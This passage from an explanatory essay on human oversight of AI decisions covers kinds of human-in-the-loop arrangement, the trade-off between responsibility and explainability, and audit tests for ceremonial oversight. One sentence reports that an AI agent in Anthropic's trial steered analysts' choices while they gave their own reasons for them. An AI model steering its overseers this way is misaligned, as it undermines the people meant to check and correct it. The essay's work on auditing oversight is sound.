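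| Involved interaction | A Turing reduction: more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance | The driver and the machine work out times, stops and routes together | An employee says whether the postcode is relevant and what could replace a missing credit history, and the model continues from there |

Some arrangements that look strong are weak under this classification. If a reviewer can only send a rejection letter or hold it back, she is doing trivial monitoring, even when no letter goes out without her. Chiodo and colleagues apply the same label to the loan officers in the SCHUFA case, who relied so heavily on the credit score that a machine could have done their part.

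The mathematics barely accounts for human limits. In theory, twenty yes-or-no questions are equivalent to one choice from a list of 1,048,576 options, but nobody could read the list. An employee might also answer fifty real queries without thinking about any of them. Chiodo and colleagues admit that it is hard for outsiders to prove which set-up a company is using, since the software could collect someone's opinion and then not use it.

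They want the law to require at least endpoint action for high-stakes decisions, and ideally involved interaction. But more involvement can make it harder to tell who caused a mistake. Suppose the lender's model asks an employee five questions about an applicant, adjusts its calculation after each answer and then recommends a refusal. The lender can explain the result fairly well, because the questions show which factors the model was using at each point. But if the refusal was wrong, it may be impossible to say whether the employee or the model caused it, because a poor answer about the postcode could have led the model to ask a misleading question, which then influenced the employee's next answer.

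By contrast, when one person signs off on a single score, it is clear who refused the loan but not how the score was calculated. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between responsibility and explainability unavoidable.

That is probably too strong, because it doesn't follow from the mathematics alone. If the lender kept good records, it could rerun the model with one answer changed and see whether the result was different. It couldn't rerun the employee, though, and her later answers might have been different too.

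Clear responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. When Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris caught fire in April 2019, the alarm system sent the monitoring office a short message that didn't give the exact location. The employee on duty was in his third day on the job. A guard checked the wrong attic, and more than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade. This was endpoint action, so it is clear who had to respond. But the employee hadn't written the message, planned his own training or decided that someone had to check the attic before calling the fire brigade.

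Chiodo and colleagues therefore advise courts not to blame the person in the loop by default. They point to British cases about workers who developed cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which exposure had caused the disease, so the courts held each employer liable in proportion to the time the worker had spent there. Courts could similarly divide liability for an AI system among the companies that built and used it.

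### Tests for ceremonial oversight

To tell whether oversight is ceremonial, an auditor needs evidence of what the reviewer would have done with a bad case.

*Planted errors*, like the fictional weapons in airport X-ray images, are the most direct test of whether a reviewer can spot that kind of error in her normal working conditions. A company can cheat by planting only glaring mistakes or by warning staff when a test is coming, and reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes. The practical support for planting errors comes mainly from airport security. Spatola's findings are a reason to repeat the test after months of use, but they don't show that planting errors makes reviewers of AI systems more vigilant.

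*Samples of approved cases* reveal real errors that the reviewer let through. A second person re-decides a random selection of the cases she approved, without seeing the first decision. A sample like this revealed the defective default judgments in Los Angeles. The result means little if managers choose the cases, or if the second person consults the same AI. Small samples are also falsely reassuring. If 2% of approvals are wrong, more than a third of 50-case samples will contain no errors.

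*Time per case* can show that proper review was impossible. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers graded by an AI, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Others focused on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses and felt better about their approach. A low average can therefore reflect sensible choices about which cases to check, and a high one proves little, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. Auditors should first work out how long it takes to read a file and then check whether the workload allows for it.

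*Override rates* are the easiest figures to collect and to misread. Green warns against treating overrides as proof that oversight works, since people often override correct outputs. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, and two reviewers each override 5% of its outputs. If one overrides exactly the 50 errors, no mistakes remain. If the other picks 50 cases at random, about 95 mistakes remain, half of them errors she missed and half correct outputs she overrode. A manager can also produce any override rate by setting a quota.

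The override rate becomes informative when an auditor can separate good outputs from bad ones. Allegheny's staff overrode the mandatory label more often when it was a mistake, which is better evidence of judgement than their overall override rate.

These four tests apply to people who review individual outputs. A committee that chooses safeguards makes too few decisions for an auditor to estimate its error rate, so the auditor has to review its documents instead.

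A *record of options rejected* shows whether the committee considered alternatives, including not using the system, and why it turned them down. After the decision, someone can easily invent weak alternatives to make the chosen option look good. It helps if the committee dates the list before deciding and if people outside the project can add to it. Even an honest record has limits, because the analysts in Anthropic's trial gave good reasons for choices that an AI agent had steered. Green's written justification would make such a record public, but nobody has shown that keeping one leads committees to choose better safeguards.

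*Written replies to objections* show whether an organisation dealt with what people told it. An auditor can list every objection and mark whether the organisation changed something, refused with a reason or said nothing. Amsterdam's decision to drop age from its model would count as a change, but the city would need to give a reason for rejecting the Participation Council's advice to stop. An organisation can game this test by sending standard paragraphs, or by answering minor complaints at length and the serious one in a sentence. American agencies must respond to significant public comments when they write regulations, and a court can strike down a regulation if they don't. Without a similar penalty, an organisation risks little by sending an empty reply.
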